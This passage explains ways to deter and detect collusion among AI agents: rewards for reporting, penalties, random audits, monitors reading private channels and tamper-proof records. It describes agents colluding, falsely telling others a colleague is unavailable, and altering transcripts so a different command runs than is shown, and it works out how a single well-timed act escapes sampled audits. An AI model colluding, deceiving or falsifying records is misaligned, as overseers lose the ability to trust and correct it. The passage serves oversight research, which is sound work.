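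Rewarding agents for reporting collusion makes it more reasonable to assume that a conspiracy will contain a defector. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, and the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion this way. As in the BAR model, the designer has to know what the agents value. Agents might also make false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Copies that expect to make the same choice will respond only to a reward that each of them receives even if they all report.

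Penalties work only if agents have lasting identities, but a developer can relaunch a banned agent as a slightly altered copy with a clean record. Penalties also require someone to distinguish collusion from correlation, which is difficult when agents share training data.

Random audits make it harder for agents to behave well only when someone is checking. If an auditor examines 5% of decisions and always recognises misconduct, conspirators who misbehave 20 times have a 64% chance of being caught. Those who wait and misbehave once, on a decisive occasion, have a 5% chance of being caught, so audits deter repeated misconduct better than a single serious act.

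Nakamura and colleagues tested a stricter audit on pairs of agents told to collude. A monitor read the whole private channel and posted any plans it found there to the public channel. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The monitor used the same model as the agents but still exposed them, so copies in different roles do not always protect one another.

An audit also needs records that the agents cannot alter. In the July incident, agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the ones it found were small tests.

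Checking claims against a reliable record does not require the agents to be honest or diverse. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura et al. had conspiring agents falsely tell the others that a colleague was unavailable. The others believed this in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could see a tamper-proof record of the colleague's true availability.
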